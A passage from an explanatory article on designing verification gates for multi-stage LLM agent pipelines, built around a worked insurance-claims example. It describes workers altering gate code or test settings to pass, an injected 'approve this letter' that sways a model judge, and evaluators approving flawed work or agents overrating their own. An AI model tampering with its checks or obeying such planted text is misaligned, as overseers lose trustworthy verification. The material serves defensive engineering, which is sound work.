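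Some of the gaps were in gates. STORM, a system that writes encyclopaedia-style articles, asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and requests "Yes." or "No." Its code rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so a lowercase "no" or a refusal to answer counts as approval. Gemini CLI has an optional check that uses a model to judge whether a tool call complies with a security policy. The code allows the call if the reply is empty or doesn't parse, or if the request fails. In the browser agent Skyvern, a policy check can deny a click, but the code that performs the click never reads the denial.

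The STORM and Gemini CLI checks do what engineers call failing open. The remedy is to let work move on only after an explicit pass. Any other result, including a crash, a timeout or an unknown word, should block it.

### Three verdicts and the ownership rule

A gate that blocks everything except an explicit pass still needs separate "reject" and "cannot judge" results to indicate whether another attempt could help. The two cases can be hard to tell apart.

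Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate the problem with a file that will not parse. Suppose the gate after Match reads two JSON files, the list Match has just written and the insurer's table of policy clauses, and one of them is missing a bracket. If the error is in Match's list, the gate should reject the list and send back the error message so that Match can try again. If the error is in the clause table, Match cannot repair it, so the run should stop and alert a person.

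The parser reports the same error in both cases, and sorting failures by apparent severity doesn't help either. A developer who treats every crash as a broken gate will stop the run over a missing bracket that Match could have added in seconds.

What separates the two cases is who was supposed to produce the file. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' design, the author of a loop lists in advance the files that the worker may not write, such as the gate's code and its reference data. The purpose of the list is to prevent tampering, but it also settles the verdict:

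| File that is missing, empty or unreadable | Who may write it | Verdict | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match's list | Match | Reject | Match runs again with the error message |
| The clause table | Only the insurer | Cannot judge | The run stops and a person repairs the table |

The only other permitted reason for "cannot judge" is that the pipeline called the gate incorrectly. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that if a gate always finishes and follows this rule, exactly one of the three verdicts applies to any state of the files. Software can determine which one from the files and the list, without consulting the worker or the run's history.

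Under this rule, an empty file from the worker never justifies "cannot judge". A carelessly written check may still pass the file, but that is a fault in the check's condition and needs a different fix.

Before Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote the rule down, 24 of the checkers in their catalogue returned "cannot judge" when the worker's file was empty or malformed. A worker that produced broken JSON therefore ended the run, even though the gate already had the information needed for another attempt. The error also distorted their tests of how often the gates were wrong. They had made 233 altered copies of good work, most of them defective, and the gates returned "cannot judge" for 84 of these, including many of the hard cases. The calculation excluded those 84, so the false-accept rate looked perfect.

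For the claims pipeline, the gate after Extract could follow this order:

```
cannot judge   if the web form or an uploaded page
               is missing or unreadable
reject         if Extract's file is missing, empty
               or does not parse
reject         if any check in the contract fails
pass           if every check ran and succeeded
otherwise      block the claim and alert a person
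```

A gate may also read the output of an earlier stage. The gate after Match needs Extract's list to check that no item has disappeared. Match isn't allowed to modify that list, so if the list doesn't parse, the gate returns "cannot judge". The list parsed when it passed the gate after Extract, so either something has damaged it since or the earlier gate is faulty.

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for agents that call tools. Its monitor blocks a proposed call that would break a rule, and the agent looks for another step in a plan that software verified beforehand. If a tool returns a result that violates the tool's own contract, the monitor aborts the run, because the plan's verification relied on that contract. In 207 tasks with four models, no SOTERIA run broke a rule, while the best alternative reached 93% conformance. A model drafted the rules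 and the researchers corrected them by hand, so the result doesn't cover anything the rules omitted.

A gate that depends on a network service can also fail temporarily. Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a recipe from a maker of workflow software, allows up to three attempts when a model provider is overloaded or has a server error. It doesn't retry if the request is invalid or the model no longer exists, because another attempt would also fail. The insurer's gate could handle its own calls the same way and return "cannot judge" when the attempts run out. Match would not need to run again in either case.

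### Keeping the worker away from the gate

The worker should be able to influence the verdict only by improving the work. Bhardwaj and colleagues set three conditions for this, which they call structural independence. The worker and the gate are separate objects, the worker cannot write the gate's code, and the gate does not read the transcript of what the model wrote as it worked.

A validation step in the same code repository as the worker is common, but it meets only the first condition. A person or coding agent can change both the work and its test in a single commit. The validator also often receives the worker's summary along with the work, so a persuasive summary can affect the verdict.

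Bhardwaj and colleagues' software scans the files after each of the worker's turns to enforce the ban on writing to protected files. It ends the run if a protected file has changed or disappeared, or if a new file matches a protected pattern. It also looks for changes to the settings that determine which tests a test runner collects, because a worker could use such changes to pass without touching the gate.

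In the claims pipeline, Assess might end its answer with "I have checked every amount against the invoices." The gate should receive the figures, the policy and the invoices without that sentence, and make the comparison itself.

The reason fields in the contract are a weak point because they let the worker's own account back in as part of its output. If Extract lists page 6 as having no items and gives "blank" as the reason, the gate should check that the page is blank. Code can count the words that text recognition found on page 6 and reject the list if there are more than a few.

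Even a structurally independent gate can make the same mistakes as the worker, especially when one model does the work and writes the gate. Suppose cover begins on 1 April and a Canadian plumber's invoice is dated 03/04/2026, meaning 3 April. Extract reads the month first and records 4 March, before cover began. The gate's code also reads the month first, because the same model wrote it, so the gate confirms the wrong date even though Extract never touched the gate.

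Using a different model for the gate and having a person review the gate's code both make such shared mistakes less likely. The insurer can also follow the call-site study and give whoever writes the contract a description of the stage's task but not the worker's prompt or code.

### Code checks and model judges

A gate can run ordinary code, or it can ask a model, called a judge, to read the work and give a verdict. Code takes little compute, normally gives the same answer each time, and is unaffected by text addressed to a model. But a developer must first turn the requirement into a rule.

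A gate can be written as code more often than one might expect. All the gates in Bhardwaj and colleagues' catalogue of 69 loops are code, although the tasks include legal, financial and clinical documents. They test whether an objective is measurable by checking for a numeric target, a unit and a deadline, and whether prose is readable by requiring an average of no more than 25 words per sentence. The readability rule is a crude proxy, since short sentences can be incomprehensible. An earlier version of another check accepted an operations manual that had all seven required headings but no text under any of them.

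Some of the insurer's requirements can't be written as rules. Code can confirm that the letter contains the right amounts and clause numbers, but it can't easily tell whether the letter's explanation of a cap matches the clause, or whether the facts of a claim amount to gradual damage. A model judge can assess both, but it makes mistakes too.

An engineer at Anthropic who built a system for writing whole applications found that agents confidently praised their own mediocre work. Making a separate evaluator strict was much easier than making the working agent self-critical. But in early runs the evaluator was lenient too. It identified real problems, then rated them as not serious and approved the work. The engineer read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its prompt. The grading was reasonable only after several rounds of this, and the evaluator still missed some bugs in features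 it hadn't tested thoroughly.

The safest way to use a judge is to add it to a code check and require both to pass. Let α be a gate's rate of false accepts among bad work, and β its rate of false rejects among good work. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that

α(both) ≤ α(code) and β(both) ≥ β(code).

Work passes the combined gate only if it passes the code check, so the combined gate stops any bad work that the code check would have stopped. It also rejects any good work that fails the code check, and the judge may reject more good work.

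Suppose the insurer tests its gates on 1,000 letters, of which 100 are bad and 900 are good. These illustrative results depend on how far the two checks overlap:

| Gate | Bad letters passed, of 100 | Good letters rejected, of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Code check alone | 20 | 9 |
| Model judge alone | 40 | 45 |
| Both must pass | 0 to 20 | 45 to 54 |
| One pass is enough | 40 to 60 | 0 to 9 |

The inequalities hold for any judge, even an unreliable one or one that an attacker controls. A customer who hides "approve this letter" in an upload may get the judge to approve it, but the letter must still pass the code check. If passing one gate were enough, the judge's approval would bypass the code check. Bhardwaj and colleagues' software therefore combines gates only by requiring all of them to pass.

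However, the proof does not show that a judge is worth having. In the worst case in the table, the judge catches none of the 20 bad letters and rejects 45 more good ones. The combined gate then passes 866 letters instead of 911, and the share that are bad rises slightly, from 2.2% to 2.3%. The judge is useful only if it catches bad letters that the code misses, and the insurer has to test this on its own claims.

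Temporal's recipe follows the same principle. A model decides whether a user's text is safe, needs review or should be blocked, and then code checks the text for banned words, phone numbers and email addresses. The code can change a verdict only to "block". In one example, the model rates a friendly message containing an email address as safe, and the code blocks it. The record includes the model's reasoning and the rule that overrode its verdict. The insurer would benefit from such a record too, because repeated disagreements between its code and its judge would point to a weakness in one of them.

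### What laboratories and frameworks provide

Current agent software differs a good deal in who decides that work is finished. In July, Microsoft (2026) released its Agent Framework's harness, the program that runs a model's tools and keeps it working. It includes approval rules for tools and a configurable limit on repeated tool calls. A feature that reruns the agent until it meets a completion condition was not yet released, though developers could switch it on and got a warning if they did. InfoQ (2026) reported the same in August. As Bhardwaj and colleagues note, the condition runs in the same runtime as the agent, so the framework doesn't itself ensure that the two are independent.

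According to Bhardwaj and colleagues, DeepSeek's open-source harness gives one fixed objective to a series of fresh workers, up to a maximum number of rounds, and accepts a worker's own declaration that the objective is complete. DeepSeek, which describes the harness as a developer preview, acknowledges in its documentation that no independent evaluator checks the declaration and leaves that check to a separate layer. The software does check who is entitled to declare a goal complete, which prevents unauthorised declarations but not mistaken ones.

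Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a /goal command that lets a user set a condition such as "all tests pass". VentureBeat reports that a separate model then checks after every step whether the agent has met the condition. It also reports that OpenAI lets the working model decide when it is done, though users can add their own evaluators. Developers who use LangGraph or Google's Agent Development Kit have to build the evaluator themselves.

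A separate evaluator is of limited use if it sees only what the worker wrote. According to *Completion evaluator*, Nuko Nova Dynamics' documentation for a rival plugin, the model behind /goal reads the transcript but can't open files or run tools. If that is right, the model has to infer from the agent's own words whether a build succeeded. This may be good enough for casual use, but it would not meet the condition that a gate checks the work itself rather than the worker's account of it.

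The evaluator that Anthropic's engineer built opens the finished application in a browser, clicks through it like a user and grades it against several criteria. If any grade falls below its threshold, the work fails. Before the working agent writes code, it and the evaluator agree on what will count as done. One of these agreements had 27 criteria for a single part of a game-making program.

The full system cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent with the same prompt, but its game was playable, while the single agent's did not respond to the controls. That comparison rests on one pair of runs. With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer ran the evaluator only at the end and found it unnecessary for tasks the model already handled reliably. It was still useful on harder work. In a music program, it found that the record button changed state but captured no sound. Stronger models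 have come out since, so fewer tasks probably need such an evaluator now.

*UCAgent* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a research system for testing chip designs, comes closest to the claims pipeline. It divides the job into 31 stages, each with its own coded checker, and work advances only when the checker passes it. If the work fails, the model receives a specific error message and tries again. The researchers set the number of stages by splitting the ones that caused the most retries.

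They also had trouble with wording that drifted between stages. In one case, a model changed "overrun" in a specification to "overflow" in the test plan and added an "underrun" that wasn't in the specification. The researchers now require labels on every function and test point, and the checkers reject output whose labels are missing or don't match those from earlier stages. These labels resemble the item numbers in the claims pipeline and have the same limitation. The model attaches them itself, so a matching label doesn't prove that the test examines the right behaviour.

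### Responsibility for the whole result

A pipeline can have a gate at every handoff and still have nobody who checks the finished result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine that used the same model. Each team had a project manager and eight coders, each working on one module. In one task, the agents had to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

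The teams' programs were less safe. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The difference was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less with two weaker models. On another task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest difference, at 3 points, so a model's result on one task was a poor predictor of its result on the other.

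To find out why single agents did better than teams, Srinivasan and colleagues had a model check the transcripts for three behaviours: testing the assembled program, noticing harm and trying to fix it. On the sepsis task, the single agent's estimated advantage across models fell from 24 points to 4 once the analysis accounted for these behaviours. Agents in teams tended to stay within their own module, even when they saw a problem they would have fixed if working alone. The evidence is correlational, and on the news task the behaviours explained the difference consistently for only one model.

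In the experiment, requiring a reviewer to approve each module before its coder could finish did not reliably help. This setup resembles a pipeline with a model judge at each handoff. Asking the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either, and on the sepsis task, neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for that safety.

The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification for everyone before dividing up the work, and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the assembled program, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of single agents. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and their reviewers were also models, so the failure of review is weak evidence about gates that run code.

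The insurer could make one agent or one employee responsible for each claim from upload to letter, with authority to correct the output of any stage. Whoever has that authority can make mistakes like any other worker, so the letter still has to pass a separate gate that compares it with the web form and the invoices before it goes to the customer.

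## How often to check, and how much bad work still passes

Catching errors early reduces reruns, but with a gate at every handoff, the insurer runs four checks on every claim, even those with no errors. So it has to decide how far apart to place its checks. It also needs to know how much bad work gets past them, because each new attempt is another chance for bad work to pass an imperfect gate.

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for how often to check and how much bad work still passes, and reports several tests on GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model.

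### The cost of checking every few steps

Suppose a job has n steps in a row, and each step goes wrong with probability e if everything before it was right. After every k steps, a check examines that segment. If the segment contains an error, all k steps run again. With k = 1 this is a plain retry, and with a larger k it is a return round. A step takes 1 unit of work and a check takes c units. For now, assume the check never makes a mistake.

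1. A segment passes only if all k of its steps are right, which has probability (1 − e)^k.
2. It therefore needs 1/(1 − e)^k tries on average, just as a die needs six rolls on average to show a six.
3. Each try costs k steps and one check, or k + c.
4. The job contains n/k segments.

Multiplying the number of segments, the cost of a try and the average number of tries gives the expected cost of the job:

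T(k) = (n/k)(k + c)(1 − e)^(−k)

Zhao and colleagues tested this on chains of 16 arithmetic steps. In each step, GPT-6 Astra multiplied a number by a constant, added another constant and kept the last 16 digits. Its error rate in calibration was 4.9% per step. If a check takes as much work as a step, a chain checked every four steps should take 4 × 5 × 1.222, or about 24.4, steps' worth of work. The measured total was 24.2, with a 95% interval from 22.3 to 26.3.

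The formula gives these costs for other intervals and other prices of a check, rounded to whole steps:

| Steps between checks | Check costs 1 step | Check costs 4 steps | Check costs 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 84 | 286 |
| 2 | 27 | 53 | 159 |
| 4 | 24 | 39 | 98 |
| 8 | 27 | 36 | 72 |
| 16 | 38 | 45 | 71 |

Checking after every step requires at least 16 checks. With a single check at the end, about 55% of runs contain an error somewhere, and the whole chain has to run 2.2 times on average. The interval that minimizes total work lies between these extremes unless a check takes very little or very much work. As the work per check rises across the three levels tested, the best interval goes from 4 to 8 to 16 steps in both the formula and the measurements. At the highest level, the formula predicts almost the same total work for intervals of 8 and 16 steps, so the agreement there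 is weaker evidence.

### Choosing the interval

Calculus gives the best interval directly. Writing β for −ln(1 − e), which is close to e when errors are rare, the cost is lowest at

k* = ½(√(c² + 4c/β) − c).

For e = 0.049 and c = 1, this is 3.99. When k* isn't a whole number, the best choice is one of the two whole numbers next to it.

If errors are rare and checks take little work, k* is roughly √(c/e). A check that takes four times as much work should then happen half as often. J. W. Young found a similar square-root rule for how often a computer should save its state in case of a crash. His interval is √2 times as long because a crash destroys only half a segment of work on average, while a failed check here discards the whole segment. The approximation is poor when checks take a lot of work. For c = 16 and the same error rate, it gives 18 steps, while the exact formula gives 11.6.

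Comparing T(1) with T(2) shows that checking every step is best when c is below 2e/(1 − 2e). At an error rate of 4.9%, a check would have to take less than about 11% of the work of a step. At 10%, the limit rises to 25%.

Checking after every step is also best when the work a check takes grows in proportion to the number of steps it covers. A judge that has to read every intermediate result reads just as much in one long check as in several short ones, so waiting saves nothing and leaves more steps to redo after each failure. If each check also takes a fixed amount of work, only that fixed part is a reason to wait.

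For the claims pipeline, with four stages and a 10% error rate at each, the formula gives these illustrative costs, measured in stages:

| Where the checks are | Code, at 0.05 of a stage | Model judge, at 1 stage | Person, at 10 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every stage | 4.7 | 8.9 | 48.9 |
| After Match and Draft | 5.1 | 7.4 | 29.6 |
| After Draft only | 6.2 | 7.6 | 21.3 |

The insurer should therefore run code checks at every handoff and save human review for the end. It can also combine different kinds of check. Zhao and colleagues calculate the cost of combining a cheap, imperfect check on each step with a perfect, more expensive one on each segment. In their example of a 1,020-step job with a 5% error rate per step, segment checks alone cost at least 1.81 per step, and two cheap checks on every step cost 1.63. One cheap check on every step plus a segment check every 51 steps cost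 1.41.

The same holds for the insurer. Suppose its code gates pass 20% of bad work and reject 5% of good work, and a judge that makes no mistakes reads each letter. The total is 6.4 stages per claim, compared with 7.4 for the best arrangement that uses only the judge. The code gates catch most errors when only one stage needs rerunning, so the judge seldom sends a claim back through all four.

### Spacing in other kinds of work

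More frequent checks also have diminishing returns for robots. In *Agentic Robot* (2025), a vision-language model checked a robot's progress every 10, 20 or 50 steps. On long tasks, the robot succeeded 55.8% of the time with checks every 50 steps and 61.8% with checks every 20. Checking every 10 steps brought no further gain, and each task took over 15 seconds longer than with checks every 50.

Equal spacing is a simplification, because the formula treats every step as an equally good place to check. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) compared checks at fixed intervals with checks at events that a system had learned to recognise, using the same large model for both. Even at its best setting, fixed spacing cost substantially more per task. On WebArena, a set of web tasks averaging about ten steps, it was also notably less accurate, because a check every three,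 five or seven steps could easily come too early or too late. In a pipeline, the handoffs are obvious places to check, but some are more valuable than others. A check after Extract protects three later stages, so the insurer should place one there even if equal spacing would skip it.

The formula leaves out people's time. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking travel. After noticing a mistake, people typically went through the history from the beginning to find its source, then corrected it and had the agent redo the rest. The researchers then built a model that includes the time all of this takes and used it to choose when to ask for confirmation. In a test with 48 people, this cut the time per task by 13.54% compared with asking only at the end, and 39 preferred it.

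That result doesn't contradict the last column of the table above. Agents on such tasks often take around 30 steps, and a person who discovers an error late can spend a long time searching through all of them. A four-stage pipeline leaves much less to search. But if the insurer's staff spend most of their time working out which stage went wrong, an earlier human check on large claims could still be worthwhile.

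### The share of accepted work that is wrong

Real gates make mistakes in both directions. If a worker tries again until the gate accepts, each attempt ends in one of three ways: right and accepted, with probability a; wrong and accepted, with probability b; or rejected. A rejection only leads to another attempt with the same chances. The share of accepted work that is wrong is therefore

q = b/(a + b).

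Suppose each worker in the claims pipeline gets 10% of claims wrong, and each gate passes 20% of bad work and rejects 5% of good work. Of 1,000 first attempts, 900 are right, and the gate accepts 855 of them. The other 100 are wrong, and the gate accepts 20 of them. So q, the share of accepted claims that are wrong, is 20/875, or 2.3%. The 125 rejected claims run again and divide in the same proportions.

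Over four stages, the share of claims with an error is 1 − (1 − 0.0229)⁴, or 8.8%, compared with 34% for the pipeline without gates. Each stage needs 1.14 attempts on average. The 8.8% figure assumes that the error rates are the same at every stage, whatever happened before. If the rates apply only to claims that every earlier stage handled correctly, the share can be at most four times the per-stage rate, or about 9.1%.

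With gates, the insurer could also keep wrong claims to 5% without better workers by reducing false accepts from 20% to 11%.

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) expresses the same result as odds. Before the gate, the odds that a piece of work is right are 9 to 1. The gate is 4.75 times as likely to accept good work as bad (95% against 20%), so after the gate the odds are 9 × 4.75, or about 43 to 1. If a gate is equally likely to accept good and bad work, the odds stay the same however many attempts the worker gets.

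False rejects also increase leakage, because they lead to more attempts, some of which produce bad work that the gate accepts. If the gate rejected half of the good work instead of 5%, the factor would fall to 2.5 and q would rise from 2.3% to 4.3%. A stricter gate reduces leakage only if it cuts the acceptance rate for bad work by a larger factor than the rate for good work.

More attempts get more claims through the gate, but they don't make the accepted claims more reliable. According to *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), with unlimited attempts the share of right answers converges to the verifier's precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) shows how low such a limit can be. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older small model, answered competition maths problems many times over, at least one answer was right for 98%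 of problems, but the most common answer was right for only about 43%.

### Hard claims and impossible ones

The 2.3% figure applies to a worker that is usually right. Suppose some claims have handwritten invoices, and Extract gets 60% of them wrong. With the same gate, a is 0.38 and b is 0.12, so 24% of the accepted lists for these claims are wrong.

For some claims, the worker can never succeed. If an invoice is illegible but the contract requires an amount for every item, Extract can only guess. If every guess is wrong and the gate passes 20% of wrong guesses, the chance that it has passed one after m attempts is 1 − 0.8^m, which is 49% after three attempts and 87% after nine.

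Retrying in this way selects for the gate's mistakes, even if the worker doesn't know the gate exists. The worker keeps guessing, and the loop stops at the first guess that the gate fails to catch. Workers that adapt to the gate's feedback can make the problem worse.

A mixture of ordinary and impossible claims shows what extra attempts buy. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are impossible and Extract gets 50 of the other 950 wrong on its first attempt. The average error rate is again 10%, and the gate is the same as before. These are the illustrative results, rounded:

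| Attempts allowed | Right lists passed | Wrong lists passed | Claims still blocked | Share of passed lists that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 855 | 20 | 125 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 938 | 35 | 26 | 3.6% |
| 9 | 939 | 54 | 7 | 5.5% |

The second and third attempts together add about 83 right lists and 15 wrong ones. The next six attempts add about one right list and 19 wrong ones. After the third attempt, nearly all the claims still in the loop are impossible, so the insurer would do better to give them to a person at that point. A developer who counted only the claims that get through would see nine attempts as an improvement.

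The pipeline must also not simply keep the last attempt when it reaches the limit. By Zhao and colleagues' formula, that policy would leave 33% of the handwritten-invoice lists wrong after three attempts. If the pipeline instead blocks every list that hasn't been accepted by then, 24% of the accepted lists would be wrong.

Experiments with maths problems show the same pattern. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic verifier accepted an answer, and had human experts check a sample of the accepted answers. The experts judged 28% of answers wrong when the model had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Two language models that checked the same kind of answers also found more errors after more attempts, but judged only 24% and 13% wrong in the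 five-to-eight group. The experts' figures may overstate how many final answers were wrong, because Rao and colleagues are partly concerned with right answers that rest on broken reasoning. For the insurer, a pass on the fifth attempt is much weaker evidence than a pass on the first, so the record of each claim should include the attempt number.

The chance of a false accept grows as a worker retries against the same gate, and this is easy to overlook in theory as well. Bhardwaj and colleagues discuss an earlier design for agent pipelines, the Graph Harness, which comes with a bound on the chance that all outputs are correct. The bound includes the chance that each stage's validation wrongly accepts an output, but not the number of attempts.

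The figures of 49% and 87% apply when the worker makes a new guess each time. If the worker resubmits the same wrong list, a code gate will normally reject it again. A model judge may give a different verdict on identical work, so rerunning it until it passes the work is dangerous. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, calculates the risk for a checker that wrongly accepts a certain item a quarter of the time. If one pass in three independent checks is enough, the item is accepted with probability 37/64, or 58%. If at least two of the three must pass, the probability is 5/32, or 16%.

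### Sixteen linked maths problems

Zhao and colleagues also tried GPT-6 Astra on less artificial work. They linked problems from the MATH-500 set into chains of 16, with each problem depending on an earlier answer. They used 30 chains for development and 70 for the test. They tested four configurations: one call for the whole chain, one call per problem with the full history, one call per problem with only the earlier results it needed, and the third setup plus a verifier that accepted or rejected each answer.

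The verified configuration did best, and it needed far less input than the one with the full history:

| Configuration | Final answer right, of 70 | Every answer in the chain right, of 70 | Input tokens per chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call for the whole chain | 65 | 64 | 1,311 |
| One call per problem, full history | 67 | 65 | 35,124 |
| One call per problem, needed results only, with verifier | 70 | 70 | 3,217 |

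The differences in reliability are small. On the stricter measure, the verified configuration succeeded on six more chains than the single call and five more than the full history. Exact tests on the paired results give p-values of about 0.03 and 0.06. For final answers, the gaps are five and three chains, which could well be due to chance. Even a score of 70 out of 70 is compatible with a true success rate of about 95%. The gaps also don't isolate the verifier's effect, because the model saw different input in each configuration.

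The experiment does show how much the value of checking depends on the error rate. If all steps were equally hard, 65 perfect chains out of 70 would correspond to an error rate of about 0.5% per step. At that rate, a perfect check that takes as much work as a step would be worth running only about every 14 steps. On the arithmetic chains, where the same model got 4.9% of steps wrong, such a check was worth running every four steps. An interval that suits one task can therefore be wasteful or risky on another, even with the same model.

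### Where the assumptions fail

A retry is rarely independent of the first attempt. When Extract reads the same blurred page twice with the same prompt, it will often make the same mistake. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), a detector flagged 540 of a model's 1,319 answers, and the model tried those questions again. Of the flagged answers, 473 were wrong, and the retry corrected only 58 of them. The other 67 were right, and the retry made 50 of them wrong. The net gain was eight questions, even though 88% of the flags were correct.

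That model was weak, answering only about 28% of questions correctly on the first attempt, so a stronger one would probably repair more. But the flagged questions were also harder than average. A success rate measured on all claims will overstate how often a second attempt works, because second attempts happen mostly on difficult claims.

Zhao and colleagues found that error rates in their arithmetic chains varied sharply from one point to another, and that a single average rate did not describe the data well. They prove that the cost formula can still give upper and lower limits. For example, if the chance of an error at each step is always between 2% and 10%, and each step and each check costs 1, the expected cost of checking a 16-step job every four steps is between 21.7 and 30.5. But the chance of an error must stay within that range after every rejection. An illegible invoice breaks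 that condition because the chance of another error is close to 100% on each attempt, and without a cap on attempts the expected cost has no limit.

Iyengar measured how much an average success rate can overstate the benefit of retrying. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved the maths problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. The figure calculated from the rates for individual problems was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Switching models would help less than if they failed on different problems, since Gemma-7B tended to fail on the same ones. Both models are old and small, but uneven difficulty is likely in any collection of insurance claims. The insurer should run its workers several times on a sample of claims with known answers, and look at the spread of success rates as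 well as the average.

Gates also share mistakes. A second gate with the same error rates would cut the 2.3% leakage to about 0.5% if its mistakes were independent of the first gate's, but would change nothing if it passed everything the first gate passes. In Iyengar's data, at least six of eight model judges accepted a third of the wrong answers to one set of maths problems. Taking a majority vote among judges could lower precision on those problems, because voting amplifies the majority's verdict, including errors the judges share. Voting did not lower precision on a set of science questions.

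Aksu proves a related limit, that no series of checks on the same evidence can do better than the best possible decision from that evidence. Five judges who see only Assess's figures will not discover the missing dehumidifier. If the insurer adds a second gate, giving it the invoices helps more than choosing a different model.

The least realistic assumption is that a check on a whole segment is perfect. In their last test, Zhao and colleagues used a rule fixed in advance to choose between policies such as no checks, voting, checking every step and checking every segment, with at most 10% of chains allowed to fail. The rule chose a segment check every four steps. On 100 new chains, this was the lowest-cost policy that met the target, with one failure and a cost of 25.2, exactly as forecast. But the segment check was code that combined the known constants of the steps into one formula and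 computed the right result. Zhao and colleagues did not include that calculation in the cost.

The insurer has no such code, since a program that could compute the right letter would make the pipeline unnecessary. A gate can compare the letter with the total on the form, the policy and the invoices, but it will miss some errors. If this gate also passes 20% of bad letters and rejects 5% of good ones, and each rejection sends the claim back through all four stages, the share of wrong letters falls from 8.8% to about 2.0%. That figure assumes that the last gate misses different errors from the earlier gates.

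## Deciding where rejected work goes and what goes with it

Sending every rejected claim back through all four stages is simple but repeats a lot of good work. Most rejections can be resolved with less effort, and some have a cause that no rerun can fix.

### Where rejected work can go

The insurer has six choices. The last column shows what has to run again if the gate after Assess rejects a claim.

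| Choice | When it fits | What runs again |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical repair | Only one correction is possible, and code can make it | The gate |
| Retry in the same stage | The stage had the right input and produced the wrong output | Assess |
| Return to the previous stage | The error began one stage back | Match, Assess |
| Return to the earliest stage at fault | The error began further back | Extract, Match, Assess |
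| Restart | Nobody can tell where the error began, or the customer has changed the claim | Everything, from a fresh copy of the form and uploads |
| A person | Information is missing, or the decision is beyond the pipeline's authority | Nothing until the person answers |

A program can choose among them in this order:

1. If the verdict is "cannot judge", stop and tell a person what is missing.
2. If code can work out the only possible correct value, let it make the repair, record the change and run the gate again.
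3. Otherwise, compare the rejected stage's input with the original claim. If the input was right, retry that stage.
4. If the input was already wrong, go back through the saved outputs until you reach a stage that had the right input and produced the wrong output. Run the pipeline again from there.
5. If the comparison doesn't settle the matter, restart.
6. If the claim itself lacks the information, or has used up its budget, give it to a person.

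Three rejected claims show how this works.

The contract requires invoice dates in the form 2026-04-03. If Extract writes "3 April 2026", code can rewrite it because it has only one reading. But "03/04/2026" could mean 3 April or 4 March, so code would have to guess. Extract should instead reread the invoice and look for a date that settles the order, such as a due date of 25/04/2026. If there isn't one, a person has to ask the plumber.

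Suppose Extract drops the dehumidifier from the claim, and the gate after Extract has no sum check to catch the omission. The gate after Assess then rejects the claim because the amount is $3,270 instead of the expected $3,500. Assess and Match both received only four items, worth $3,770, so their input was already wrong. Extract received every page, including the dehumidifier invoice, so the claim goes back to Extract and three stages run again. Retrying Assess first, then going back to Match, and only then to Extract would take six stage runs (1 + 2 + 3).

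When the gate after Match can't find the customer's policy, it returns "cannot judge". If the file doesn't exist, the insurer's staff have to supply it. If Match had read the policy, only the gate runs again. If Match didn't have the policy either, its clause numbers have no basis, and Match has to redo them.

### Why the stage that fails a check is often not at fault

Assess failed the check on the dehumidifier claim although its arithmetic was correct. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a method for tracing an agent's errors back from a user's complaint, separates the origin of an error from its propagation and its manifestation. In the paper's example, an agent assumes that a parameter is 40 without opening the configuration file, which sets it to 42. A later step calculates with 40. The last step shows the user the result, and the user asks why the agent used 40. In the dehumidifier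 claim, the error originated in Extract, propagated through Match and became visible in Assess.

Always blaming the earliest stage that handled the data would be just as wrong. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), which presents another tracing method, describes a program that correctly finds the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart, Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the wrong answer carries through to the end.

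To tell these cases apart, a router has to look at what each stage received and how the stage used it. BLADE treats every transfer of information as an informal contract under which the receiver should preserve the meaning, respect the task's requirements, and not treat a guess as a fact. A model audits each transfer, judging whether the receiver kept the contract, broke it, passed on an earlier error, or repaired one. It then reads the whole run with these findings and picks the decisive step, which may be one the audit did not flag.

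Some failures occur because the handoff between two stages left something out, even though neither stage was at fault. Showing the earlier stage the source again doesn't help in these cases.

### How well automated methods find the fault

Research on this problem grew quickly after the release of Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a decisive error as one whose correction would turn the failure into a success, and the task is to find the earliest such error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step. The task was also hard for the three experts who labelled the failures, who spent about 84 hours on it and were initially unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

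Newer models do much better on the same benchmark. For Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, five recent closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic read the transcripts and named the failing step. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, took a different approach and trained a small ranking program on labelled failures. The best figures from these studies and BLADE are:

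| Method | Failures | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
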